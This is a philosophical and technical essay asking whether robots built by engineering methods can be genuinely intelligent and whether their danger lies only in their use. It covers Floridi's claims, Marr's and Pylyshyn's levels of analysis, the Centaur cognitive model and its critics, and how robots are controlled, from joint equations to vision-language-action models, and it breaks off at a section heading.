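# Whether Robots Built by Engineering Methods Can Be Genuinely Intelligent, and Whether Their Danger Lies Only in Their Use

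## The two claims and the words they depend on

Robots are machines that sense their surroundings and act on them by moving, without a person steering every motion. They weld car bodies, vacuum floors, fetch goods in warehouses and drive passengers around cities. Nearly all of them were built to do a job, and most of their builders did not try to copy how a mind works. Some philosophers and roboticists conclude from this that such robots cannot be genuinely intelligent, and often add that the only danger lies in how people use them.

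The philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote in *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (2011) that "artefacts can be smart without being intelligent". Joanna Bryson and Philip Kime argued in *Just an Artifact* (2011) that the danger lies in "the potential for misuse, either through carelessness or malevolence", by the people who control the machines.

Floridi had in mind Watson, an IBM system that answers questions in ordinary language. It had recently beaten its human opponents at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, which he took as proof only that it was smart. Read strictly, his sentence claims that some smart artefacts lack intelligence, so others might still have it. But he goes further in the same essay, where he credits robot companions with "the intelligence of a toaster", and in a letter to The New York Review of Books he extends the comparison to smart technologies in general. The Moritz College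 of Law announced his later talk, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, with the phrase "a decoupling of successful agency from intelligence". The phrase means that, on his view, machines now get things done in the world without any intelligence.

In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi also ties this to the question of danger, arguing that successful agency without intelligence does not lead to the Singularity, the imagined moment when machines outgrow human intelligence and control. The two claims are attractive together because, if a robot is no more intelligent than a toaster, it seems sensible to worry about the person using it rather than about what the robot might do.

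### The method argument

None of this yet explains why a robot that does its job well should fail to be intelligent. One answer, the method argument, is that robots cannot be genuinely intelligent because the methods used to build them do not model cognition. Different authors supply different parts of this argument, and the full version needs four premises.

1. People build today's robots by engineering methods.
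2. Those methods aim at performance and do not model cognition.
3. Whether a system is intelligent depends on the process inside it and not only on its behaviour.
4. A process that was not modelled on cognition is not of the right kind.

Therefore today's robots are not intelligent.

"Engineering methods" here means setting a task and a measure of success, such as parcels packed per hour, and keeping whatever design scores well. Floridi's essay likewise contrasts an engineering side of AI, which reproduces the results of intelligent behaviour, with a cognitive side, which tries to produce intelligence itself. Premises 1 and 2 are therefore claims about what happens in workshops and laboratories, which anyone could check by observation, but observation would not settle premises 3 and 4, which are philosophical.

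The argument is valid if premise 3 means that a system needs a process of the right kind to be intelligent at all. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise. Rejecting a premise removes this reason for saying that no robot is intelligent, but it does not show that any robot is.

The premises concern today's robots. They apply to the robots of 2040 only if people keep building robots in the same way, and the argument can move from "are not intelligent" to "cannot be" only on that condition. It would not apply to a machine deliberately modelled on a mind or a brain, and some writers who distrust engineering AI are hopeful about such machines. The computer scientist Diane Law (1994), in *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence*, set aside AI work with narrow practical goals because it is "in no way concerned with human cognition", which is close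 to premise 2. She gave that work no further thought, which suggests something like premise 4. She hoped that real machine thought would come from artificial neural networks that resemble the physical structure of the brain more closely.

Premise 3 has both defenders and critics. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave the name psychologism to the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. *AGI as Second Being* (2025) is more demanding. It denies that a system is intelligent, however much it can do, unless it generates structures, coordinates reasons and sustains an identity through time. David Poole and Alan Mackworth take the opposite view in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the opening section of their well-known textbook, where they write that "acting intelligently is being intelligent".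 Someone who agrees with them will reject the argument at premise 3, before reaching premise 4.

### The use claim

The second claim, the use claim, is that the danger of robots lies in how people use them and not in the robots themselves. Bryson and Kime put AI in the same class as factories, advertising, weapons and political systems, all of which can do great harm when people use them maliciously or carelessly. Installing a robot arm without a guard rail counts as "misuse" in their sense, even if the company means no harm.

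The use claim does not mention minds, and Bryson and Kime make it without denying that machines can reason. They write that language and reason "are no longer uniquely human", and they blame exaggerated fears of AI partly on our failure to get used to this. So at least one prominent statement of the use claim comes from people who would not put things as Floridi does, which is a first sign that the two claims are separable, even though they are often made together.

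### Artefact, robot, cognition

An engineered artefact is a thing that people make on purpose to serve a function. A footprint is man-made but usually doesn't qualify, because nobody made it on purpose. A child doesn't qualify either, because even if the parents planned it, the child is not there to serve a function. William Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, a defence of the possibility of machine intelligence, gives the usual examples of furniture, houses and cars, then asks about birds' nests and beehives, which are also manufactured in a sense but which we count as part of nature. The definition here excludes them because it requires human makers, but it includes robots. Calling a robot an artefact means that people made it to serve a function, and implies nothing about what goes on inside it.

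A robot is an artefact with a body, sensors and motors, whose own program turns what it senses into what it does next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* uses the shorter phrase "embodied machines". By this definition, neither Watson nor a chess program is a robot. Philosophers often treat programs and robots interchangeably, which is mostly harmless because any thinking a robot did would have to take place in its program. It is unclear how simple a machine can be and still count as a robot. Floridi describes a dishwasher as a robot with its own enclosed workspace, and a modern dishwasher does have sensors, a pump and a small program, but whether it counts as a robot should not affect anyone's view of machine intelligence.

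Cognition is the set of processes by which a system perceives, learns, remembers, reasons and decides. Rapaport prefers the word to "intelligence", partly because "intelligence" makes people think of IQ and the very bright, whereas the founders of AI were interested in abilities that every ordinary person has, such as vision, language, memory and common sense. He also points out that cognition need not be human, since elephants have it and extraterrestrials might have it without anything like a brain.

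This affects how to read premise 2. To model cognition is to build something meant to work the way a mind does, whether that mind is a person's, a rat's or a bee's. The premise is also about what the builders were copying, and it leaves open what they ended up with. Premise 4 covers whether a team that had never studied psychology could produce a machine that perceives and decides, so a definition of modelling cognition must not settle that in advance.

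### Three senses of intelligence

A good deal of the quarrel about robots comes from people using "intelligent" for different things. Three of them need to be kept apart.

Many engineers use "intelligent" to mean successful at tasks. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, defined the field in 1968 as the science of getting machines to do things that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, who coined the name "artificial intelligence", held a similar view in his *Review of John Haugeland's "Artificial Intelligence"* (1987). Haugeland, a philosopher, had left commercial expert systems out of his book because they did not claim to apply psychological principles. McCarthy thought Haugeland had fundamentally misunderstood the subject. He saw AI as a branch of computer science that studies how a machine should decide how to achieve goals with the information and computing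 power it has. He compared it with linear programming, a mathematical technique for finding the best value of a quantity under constraints, which nobody judges by whether it works the way a mind does.

Block instead uses "intelligence" to mean "the possession of thought or reason". A dull student and a brilliant one are both intelligent in this sense because both have thoughts, while a pocket calculator that beats them both at long division may not be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between whether machines can think at all and whether they can reach the human level. Block's sense goes with the first question, so a robot with the thoughts of a mouse would be enough to refute the conclusion of the method argument.

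The remaining sense of intelligence is coping with an open environment, one that the designers did not fix or list in advance, such as a street or a stranger's kitchen. The robotics engineer James Albus defined intelligence in 1991 as a system's ability "to act appropriately in an uncertain environment", and he counted an action as appropriate if it raises the chance of success. *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, which quotes him, correctly observes that definitions of this type identify intelligence entirely with intelligent behaviour. Albus's sense shares this feature with plain success at tasks, but it adds uncertainty. The addition matters because a machine can be superb at a task under conditions arranged for it and useless everywhere else.

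A robot arm in a warehouse, with a camera above it and a suction cup at the end, lifts shampoo bottles and boxed toys out of bins and drops them into customers' parcels. If it handles more items per hour than a human worker and makes fewer mistakes, is it intelligent?

If intelligence means success at tasks, the robot is intelligent at this task, and its pick rate is sufficient evidence. In Block's sense, the pick rate leaves the question open, because the answer depends on whether anything in the machine amounts to having a thought about a bottle. People who agree about every fact of the arm's performance can still disagree about that. The warehouse is a poor place to test for intelligence in Albus's sense, which concerns open environments, because the lighting is constant, the bins are always in the same spot, and nothing unexpected wanders through. In robotics, the envelope is the space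 that a robot can reach. Floridi extends the term to surroundings that people have shaped to suit a machine's limited abilities, including industrial buildings "carefully tailored around their artificial inhabitants". Testing the robot in Albus's sense would mean putting it in a kitchen that it had never encountered and asking it to unpack the shopping. If it failed there, it would be intelligent in the first sense but not in Albus's, and the question would still be open in Block's.

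The method argument works only if "intelligent" is used in Block's sense. If it means "success at tasks", premise 3 is false, because a parcel is correctly packed whatever process packed it. The premise is hardly more plausible if it means "coping with an open environment". The inner process may well explain why one robot copes and another does not, but whether a robot copes is a fact about what it does. Floridi's slogan can naturally be read to mean that an artefact can be smart in the engineers' sense without being intelligent in Block's. It follows that a video of a robot folding laundry does not by itself refute Floridi, and that he does not disagree with an engineer who calls the robot intelligent and means only that the shirts come out folded.

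Consciousness is a further question again, since whether a system feels anything is one matter and whether it thinks, reasons or copes is another.

### What "genuine" adds

Something can be both artificial and genuine, but people who doubt robots often treat the two words as opposites when they say that the machines have artificial intelligence but not genuine intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), the book that McCarthy reviewed, Haugeland gave the example of a synthetic diamond, which is man-made but still a diamond, unlike a simulated diamond, which only looks like one.

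Gemology supports him. According to James Shigley, in *Identifying Lab Grown Diamonds*, the chemical and physical properties of factory-made diamonds correspond very closely to those of natural ones, and it is a mistake to call them imitations. Cubic zirconia is an imitation because it is a different substance that also sparkles. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* uses tsunamis to show that the distinction between natural and artificial is separate from the one between real and fake, and that all four combinations occur. An earthquake causes a natural, real tsunami. A large enough bomb on the sea floor would cause an artificial one that was just as real and would also drown people. A tsunami in a film is artificial and fake, and a mirage that looks like a tsunami is natural and fake.

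Partly for this reason, some researchers have dropped the word "artificial". *Intelligence as Computation* (2024), a paper that covers robotics, uses "synthetic intelligence" for attempts to re-create biological intelligence in artefacts. Rapaport also prefers "synthetic" to "artificial", though he likes "computational" more than either. The fact that a robot such as the picker is artificial does not settle whether its intelligence is genuine.

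The comparison with diamonds gives the other side only limited support, however. Chemists agree that a diamond is carbon with its atoms in a certain arrangement, so they can test a stone without knowing where it came from. There is no such agreement about intelligence. Origin also matters for some things. Daniel Dennett remarked in *Brainstorms* (1978) that a chemically perfect copy of Château Latour would still be a fake, whereas vodka is vodka no matter who distilled it. Premise 4 treats intelligence a little like the wine, since it rules out a process because of what the builders did or did not copy. Applied to diamonds, the same reasoning would rule out every stone whose makers had not tried to imitate the inside of the Earth.

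## Building a machine that works and modelling how a mind works

Premise 2 of the method argument, that the methods behind today's robots aim at performance and do not model cognition, assumes that these are separate projects. Floridi separated them in his 2011 essay under the heading "The Two Souls of AI". He called the engineering branch, which reproduces the results of intelligent behaviour, "astoundingly successful". He called the cognitive branch, which tries to produce the intelligence itself, "a dismal disappointment", so far behind human beings that it had not yet joined the competition. He thought most quarrels about AI were pointless because defenders cite the engineering results and detractors cite the cognitive ones.

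Floridi argued that the engineers could succeed while the cognitive scientists failed because we had been changing the world to suit the machines. Many people had assumed that a machine would need at least rudimentary intelligence to cope with a changing and unpredictable world, but on his account driverless vehicles were having less trouble because their surroundings had become better suited to machines of limited ability. This explanation is empirical, and a machine that coped well in surroundings nobody had adapted would be evidence against it.

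Both verdicts date from 2011, a year before neural networks transformed image recognition and eleven years before ChatGPT. Later events have supported the verdict of success. The verdict of failure is harder to assess, because Floridi gave no test for when cognitive AI had begun to succeed. He has not withdrawn it. Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, still wrote of "machines and algorithms that are not intelligent". They blamed part of the confusion on words that AI researchers took from psychology. In psychology, for instance, "attention" means the way an animal gives priority to signals that matter for what it is doing, whereas in a language model it is a calculation that assigns weights to words. The warning is reasonable, but finding out how much the two processes have in common requires comparing them directly, and cognitive scientists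 have worked out what such a comparison involves.

### Three ways to subtract

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn inputs into outputs. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

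One machine could store the answer to every subtraction of one whole number below a thousand from another that is at least as large, which makes 500,500 entries. To solve 305 − 148, it would look up the answer, 157, without doing any subtraction.

A binary circuit, by contrast, subtracts 148 from 305 by adding. It holds 305 as 100110001 and 148 as 010010100. It flips every digit of the second number, adds one, adds the result to the first number and drops the digit that overflows on the left. This leaves 010011101, or 157.

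A child subtracting 148 from 305 with pencil and paper starts in the right-hand column and can't take 8 from 5. The next column has a zero, so the child has to borrow from the 3. The child changes the 3 to 2, the zero to 10 and then 9, and the 5 to 15. Now 15 − 8 is 7, 9 − 4 is 5 and 2 − 1 is 1, so the answer is 157.

At Marr's computational level, the table, the circuit and the child do the same thing. They differ at the algorithmic level and in what they are made of. The material can also vary while the steps stay the same. For example, Thompson (2009) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* that an interpreter for the programming language Lisp could itself be written in C++, in machine code or even as a neural network without changing what a Lisp program means.

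The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also reach those outputs by the same steps on the same basic operations. A basic operation is one that the system carries out directly, without doing anything simpler first. If one child remembers that 15 − 8 is 7 and another counts down on her fingers, they write the same marks on the page but do not share the same basic operations. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, match weak equivalence to agreement at Marr's computational level and Pylyshyn's strong equivalence to agreement at the algorithmic level. (They rename Pylyshyn's notion "hard equivalence" and keep "strong" for a looser standard of their own, based on seven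 features of problem-solving.)

An engineer who wants correct answers can choose between the table and the circuit on price and speed. A psychologist modelling the child has more to explain, including the child's mistakes. Asked for 305 − 148, many children answer 243 because they take the smaller digit from the larger in every column (3 − 1, 4 − 0 and 8 − 5). Others answer 257 because they turn the zero into a 9 but forget to take one from the 3. In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton catalogued errors like these and treated each as the result of a faulty procedure that the child followed consistently. A good model of a child who answers 243 should predict the same kind of error in the next sum.

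Errors are not conclusive, though, because a table filled with a particular child's answers, including the wrong ones, would match that child while still only looking things up. Pylyshyn therefore gave weight to timing. A child takes longer on 305 − 148 than on 385 − 142, which requires no borrowing, but the table takes the same time on both. What the child crosses out and mutters while working is also evidence.

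### Checking programs against people

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, based their research on comparing how programs and people solve problems. In the late 1950s they and the programmer J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that compares the current state of a problem with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation cannot be applied yet, making it applicable becomes a new goal. Newell and Simon gave students logic problems, asked them to think aloud, and compared the transcripts step by step with a record of the program's steps. Where the two differed, the program had failed as a theory of how the student thought, even if it had solved the problem.

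Soar and ACT-R extend this approach from single tasks to the whole mind. Each is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and basic operations that its designers propose as the common basis of everything a person does. Soar, which Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, runs on if-then rules. When the rules do not determine what to do next, the program creates a subgoal to work it out and stores the result as a new rule, so it gets faster with practice, as people do.

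ACT-R, which comes from the psychologist John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University, includes an equation for how available a memory is:

B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

Each t is the time since one use of the memory, and d is a rate of decay, usually set at 0.5. At that setting, a use 100 minutes ago adds a tenth as much to the sum as a use one minute ago. The equation predicts how often people will forget something and how long they will take to recall it, and experiments can show these predictions to be wrong.

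IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. It looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored the resulting positions on thousands of features, and abandoned a line once it had proved worse than an alternative already found. Decades earlier, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked strong players to think aloud and found that even grandmasters rarely considered as many as a hundred positions before moving. IBM hired a grandmaster to help improve the scoring, so human knowledge went into the machine, but nobody on the Deep Blue team was trying to reproduce the way he thought. Thompson calls Deep Blue a successful artificial intelligence, but adds that its mechanisms are so unlike a grandmaster's that it explains nothing about how people play chess.

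The clear contrast between Deep Blue and ACT-R shows that people can pursue one project without the other, which is all that premise 2 presupposes.

### Centaur

A more recent system, Centaur, does not fit so neatly on either side. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned 160 psychological experiments into text, as they describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Each transcript followed one participant through a session and recorded the instructions, what the participant saw and what he or she chose. Together the transcripts contained more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. The team then took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, left its parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained these new parameters to predict only the human choices in the transcripts, which took about five days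 on a single graphics processor.

The team held back a tenth of the participants from training and tested Centaur on them. Each model's score was the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, specialised cognitive models 0.56 and the original Llama 0.58. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the cognitive models and 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them.

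Centaur also did well on some experiments it had not been trained on. Its training data included a task in which people fly spaceships to other planets in search of treasure, and it predicted choices well in a version with magic carpets. It also did well on a gambling task with three options after training on similar tasks with two. Its predictions tracked how long people took to respond, and its internal states predicted brain activity better than Llama's did. Binz and colleagues called it a "foundation model of human cognition", but described turning it into a theory of cognition as the next step.

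Centaur may model only people's answers, and not how they think. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that much of its advantage over cognitive models comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Centaur outperformed those models even when the researchers gave it no task, and it did worse on other tasks when they removed the history of choices.

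Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran three similar tests on the four tasks where Centaur had fitted people best. In the first they deleted the instructions but kept the description of what happened. In the second they deleted everything except the choices. In the third they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. Centaur still fitted people better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks without instructions, on all four with the order to answer J, and on two of the four with only the choices. It fitted people best with the original text, so it was making some use of the context. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

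The test with the false instruction is weaker evidence against Centaur than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what a person will do, and the person in the transcript had never seen the order to answer J and was plainly not obeying it. A psychologist who read the same transcript would also predict that the person would continue not to obey it. The tests with missing text are stronger evidence. If a model can outscore the best cognitive models without information about what the task was, then a high score is poor evidence that it has captured how people do the task. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that four tasks do not refute the wider programme but are enough "to shift the burden of proof", which seems about right.

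Centaur shows a different weakness when it has to make its own choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains this with an example of two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap halfway through. People notice after a few trials and switch machines. A model that assumes a person will repeat their last choice predicts nearly every trial correctly, because people mostly do. But if that model plays by itself, it will tend to stay with the same machine long after the odds have swapped.

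Centaur had a milder version of the same problem. When it was fed its own choices in place of a person's, it switched only weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all, while the original Llama switched more clearly. The comparison data for this task were simulated from a standard learning model, so the result bears on human behaviour only indirectly. But on a card-sorting test, Centaur made far more errors than people did, of both kinds that the test measures.

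Both teams had Centaur play a gambling task on its own, but they disagree about how closely it matched people. People explore more in this task when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect of the number of choices left. Both findings could be correct, because the teams used different measures and a player can earn as much as people do without choosing as they do. If so, Centaur resembles people on this task more in its earnings than in its choices.

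Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, report more favourable results for Centaur, which two of the four authors had also worked on. On three tasks, they measured both how well each player did and habits such as sticking with a choice after a win. Centaur's habits were much closer to people's than those of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5. A program trained to tell people from machines classified 44% of Centaur's runs as human, against at most 20% for those models. Training on human choices had evidently taught Centaur more than how to match people's final scores. These habits are still patterns in behaviour, though, and a system could acquire them without going through the steps that produce them in people.

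Critics quoted by Science (2025) pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speeds. Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, attribute such behaviour to the lack of even the most basic constraints on human cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, compare Centaur with Soar and ACT-R. No serious theory of cognition allows memories to become easier to recall the longer they go unused, and in ACT-R's equation an unused memory can only fade. They argue that Centaur could learn to reproduce data showing this impossible pattern as readily as real data. If a model could fit any pattern of behaviour, its fit to human behaviour tells us little about people. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) also disputes the breadth of Centaur's success,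 arguing that the claimed breadth counts variations of a single task as different tasks.

Richardson and colleagues call Centaur "at most weakly equivalent" to human cognition, and even that may be generous, given how it behaves when it plays alone. Centaur matters to the method argument mainly because trying to model a mind evidently doesn't guarantee a model of one. The team set out to capture human cognition, but they used engineering methods, training the machine to lower a score, and put no theory of human thinking into it. Premise 2 is about what the builders aimed at, so even where it is true, the finished machine must be examined separately.

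### From a working machine to a theory

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued that engineering success does not give us a theory of cognition. They accept that cognition may be a form of computation, but they reject the inference that we can therefore build it in practice and would come to understand it by building it. The example of the three subtractors supports their point about understanding. If you had a sealed box that always gave the right answer, you couldn't tell from its answers whether it contained a table, a circuit or a child, and a higher score would not help.

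Van Rooij and colleagues offer a proof about building such a machine. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who may use any learning method and can collect perfect examples of how people behave in various situations. She must find a program, within a fixed length, whose responses match what a person might do noticeably more often than chance would. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast general method for this task would also quickly solve a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard, that of distinguishing data that some short program fits perfectly from data that no short program fits much better than guessing. A fast solution to that problem would give fast randomised methods for the whole class of problems known as NP, which includes many famous puzzles in scheduling and logic. Almost nobody believes that such methods exist. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude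 that the learning task is intractable, meaning that the time it needs grows out of all proportion as the situations become more complex, and that any human-like systems engineers build in the near future will be "decoys".

Few would object to the assumption about NP. The problem is that "general" here means a method that would work for any pattern of behaviour in the examples, including patterns no human has ever shown. Michael Guerzhoy made this objection later in 2024, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He argued that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how situations and responses are distributed. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and taking into account that real learning systems learn some patterns much more easily than others.

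The objection is strong. Deciding whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true together is hard in the same worst-case sense, yet chip designers run programs that do it every day, because the lists they meet in practice have a structure that makes the problem easier. Human behaviour may have such a structure too. A defender of the proof can fairly reply that nobody has shown that it does, but then the question is still open.

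Centaur also poses a problem for the proof. It is a program of fixed size that learned from examples of human behaviour, and it predicts the behaviour of new people much better than chance. But the 160 text-based experiments it learned from cover a tiny part of human life, and van Rooij and colleagues could say that the difficulty begins beyond them, although the theorem alone does not show where.

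Even if the proof were repaired, it would apply only to machines that learn to behave like people. The warehouse robot arm does not need to respond as a person would, and its owners want it to drop shampoo less often than a person does. A machine also does not have to resemble a person to be intelligent in Block's sense, because having the thoughts of a mouse would be enough.

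## How today's robots are built

Premises 1 and 2 of the method argument are that builders use engineering methods and that these methods do not model cognition. Both depend on what builders do. Builders mostly use four methods, and often combine several in a single robot. A humanoid may position its hand using equations that describe its arm, keep its balance with a controller trained in simulation, and choose its movements with a large neural network trained on recordings of people.

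### Equations for the body

The oldest method starts from a physical model of the robot. The engineer gives a program the length and weight of each part of an arm, how the joints connect the parts, and the torque (turning force) that each motor can produce. The program can then calculate where the hand will be for any set of joint angles, and which torques will move it somewhere else.

Suppose the arm has to pick up a cup from a known spot on a table. The program works backwards from the cup's position to a set of joint angles that would put the gripper around it, a calculation called inverse kinematics. It plans a path from the present angles to the new ones that keeps the arm clear of obstacles. Then, hundreds of times a second, it calculates a torque for each motor. For a single joint moving slowly, the rule can be as simple as this:

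torque = G + K(q* − q) − Dv

Here q is the joint's current angle, q* is its planned angle, and v is its turning speed. G is the torque that holds the arm up against gravity. For a one-kilogram load held out level 0.6 metres from the joint, G is about 5.9 newton-metres. K pulls the joint towards the planned angle like a spring, D slows it like a shock absorber, and the engineer tunes both. Walking robots can use a similar model to look ahead. The program searches for the forces at the feet that would best keep the robot upright over the next second or so, applies the first of them, and repeats the search with new sensor readings.

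The equations describe an arm or a pair of legs, not a mind. They work well as long as someone has given the program the location of the object the robot must handle, such as a cup. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, leaves out the large majority of industrial robots in service because they follow scripts or a human operator.

### Brooks's layers

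Many early mobile robots took pictures of their surroundings, built a map from them, planned a route across the map and only then moved. If someone had shifted a chair in the meantime, the map was wrong. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, left out the map in his subsumption architecture (1986), which connects sensors to motors through several simple layers that run at once. In one early robot, the bottom layer turned the robot away from anything close, the next made it wander, and a third picked out a distant place and headed for it. A higher layer can override signals in the layers below, but the lower layers keep running. A robot heading for a far door therefore still swerves around a chair, although its program keeps no record of where the chair is.

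Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, quote the lesson Brooks drew from his insect-like robots, that it is better "to use the world as its own model". They also describe a machine that goes further, Tad McGeer's passive dynamic walker of 1990. It has legs but no motors, sensors or electronics, and it walks down a gentle slope because of the lengths and weights of its parts and the shape of its feet. On level ground it needs a few motors and a simple controller, but its body still does much of what a programmer might have expected to do in software.

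Brooks borrowed ideas from insects and evolution, but he wrote in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that he had no particular interest in demonstrating how human beings work. He wanted machines that could get around in the world by themselves, so his robots do not seem to be an exception to premise 2. iRobot, which he co-founded, later sold the Roomba vacuum cleaner, whose early models covered a floor by combining simple behaviours such as spiralling and following walls.

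### Trial and error in simulation

With both of these methods, an engineer decides what the robot will do in each kind of situation. In reinforcement learning, a policy determines this instead. The policy is a rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action. It is usually a neural network, and it starts with random settings.

Engineers first build a simulated copy of the robot and run thousands of copies in parallel. At the beginning they nearly all fall over. A formula gives each copy a reward at every moment, for example points for moving at the requested speed, with deductions for wasted energy, jerky movement and falls. The learning program then adjusts the network to make actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and less likely if they led to less. Over many rounds this pushes up the expected value of

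r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The number γ is slightly less than one, so that later rewards count for a little less.

A policy trained in one simulation may fail on the real machine, because no simulation is exact. Engineers therefore vary the simulation during training, changing the friction of the floor, the weight of the body and the delay in the motors, and giving the robot random shoves. A policy that copes with all of these is likely to work on the real robot, because the real conditions are probably within the range it has practised. The engineers then copy the network onto the real robot. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes* (2021), Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained simulated four-legged robots to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and the policy then worked on a real robot.

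Engineers give the network no information about how animals place their feet, and the reward doesn't depend on how animals walk, so this is a very clear example of premise 2.

### From "put the cup in the sink" to a motor command

Learning by trial and error requires a simulation and a score, and both are hard to provide for a task like "tidy the kitchen". The newest general-purpose robots mostly use vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. These models are appealing, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), because a robot that has learned to pick up red pencils should be able to pick up blue ones without more training, and a network that already connects words with pictures starts with some of the knowledge this requires.

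The company Physical Intelligence released one such model, π0.7, in April 2026. The paper *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes the model in enough detail to trace how it handles a single instruction. Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot to put the cup in the sink.

The robot has a camera facing forward and one on each wrist. An image encoder, a network with about 400 million adjustable numbers (parameters), turns each picture into a set of vectors, or lists of numbers. It also takes in up to five earlier frames from each camera, one second apart, so the model has a short visual memory. The model splits the instruction into words and pieces of words, then turns these and the robot's current joint angles into vectors too. All the vectors go into a network of about four billion parameters that was trained on images and text before it was connected to a robot. This network can combine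 information from different vectors, such as those for the word "cup" and the part of the picture that shows one.

A second model, or a person, can break the job into smaller steps such as "pick up the cup". A third model can generate a picture of how the scene should look after the step, with the gripper closed around the cup. Words often leave out this kind of detail. "Open the fridge door", for example, doesn't specify how to grip the handle.

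A smaller network, the action expert, produces the movement. It starts with random numbers and corrects them in five passes until they form a chunk of 50 commands, which is one second of movement on most of the robots. Each command gives a target position for every joint. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands and then switches to a new chunk computed from newer pictures, so it can respond if the cup slips. A simple spring-and-damper controller, the oldest of the four methods, turns the target positions into motor torques.

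The model learns mostly by imitation. A person operates a robot remotely, and a computer records what the cameras saw, the angles of the joints, the instruction and the movements that followed. Training then adjusts the network to

minimise −Σ log π(action | observation, instruction)

The π here is the policy, and the model's name is a play on it. π(action | observation, instruction) is the probability that the policy assigns to the action the person took, where the vertical bar means "given". The action is a chunk of commands, the observation is the camera images and joint angles, and the instruction is the text. Σ means adding up over all the recorded examples. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign makes the total, called the loss, zero or positive. If the policy gave the person's action a probability of 0.5, that example adds 0.69 to the loss, and if it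 gave only 0.01, the example adds 4.61. The policy with the lowest loss is therefore the one that gives the demonstrators' actions, taken together, the highest probability.

Movements vary continuously, so strictly π is a probability density, and π0.7 is trained to optimise an approximation. The training program mixes noise into a demonstrated chunk, and the action expert learns which way to change the numbers to recover the demonstration. This helps when people do the same job in different ways. If half the demonstrators move the cup to the left of the tap and half to the right, a network that learned the average would drive the cup into the tap. A network trained with noise can produce either route, depending on the random numbers it starts from.

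Ai and colleagues also trained their model on failures and clumsy attempts. People rated the recordings for quality from 1 to 5 and marked mistakes, and these labels became part of the text given to the model. When the robot is working, the text specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry-folding experiment, adding lower-quality recordings kept improving a model trained with the labels but could worsen one trained without them.

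π0.7's training objective, like Centaur's, rewards agreement with people. Centaur's objective served to model people, but Ai and colleagues judge π0.7 by its success rate and its successes per hour. They are pleased when the robot departs from what people demonstrated, which would count against it as a model of those people. For example, people had demonstrated shirt folding on a small two-armed robot, usually approaching the cloth with a tilted gripper. On a larger, heavier robot for which there were no folding demonstrations, π0.7 came straight down on the cloth instead, which suited the longer arms better.

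### What these robots can do

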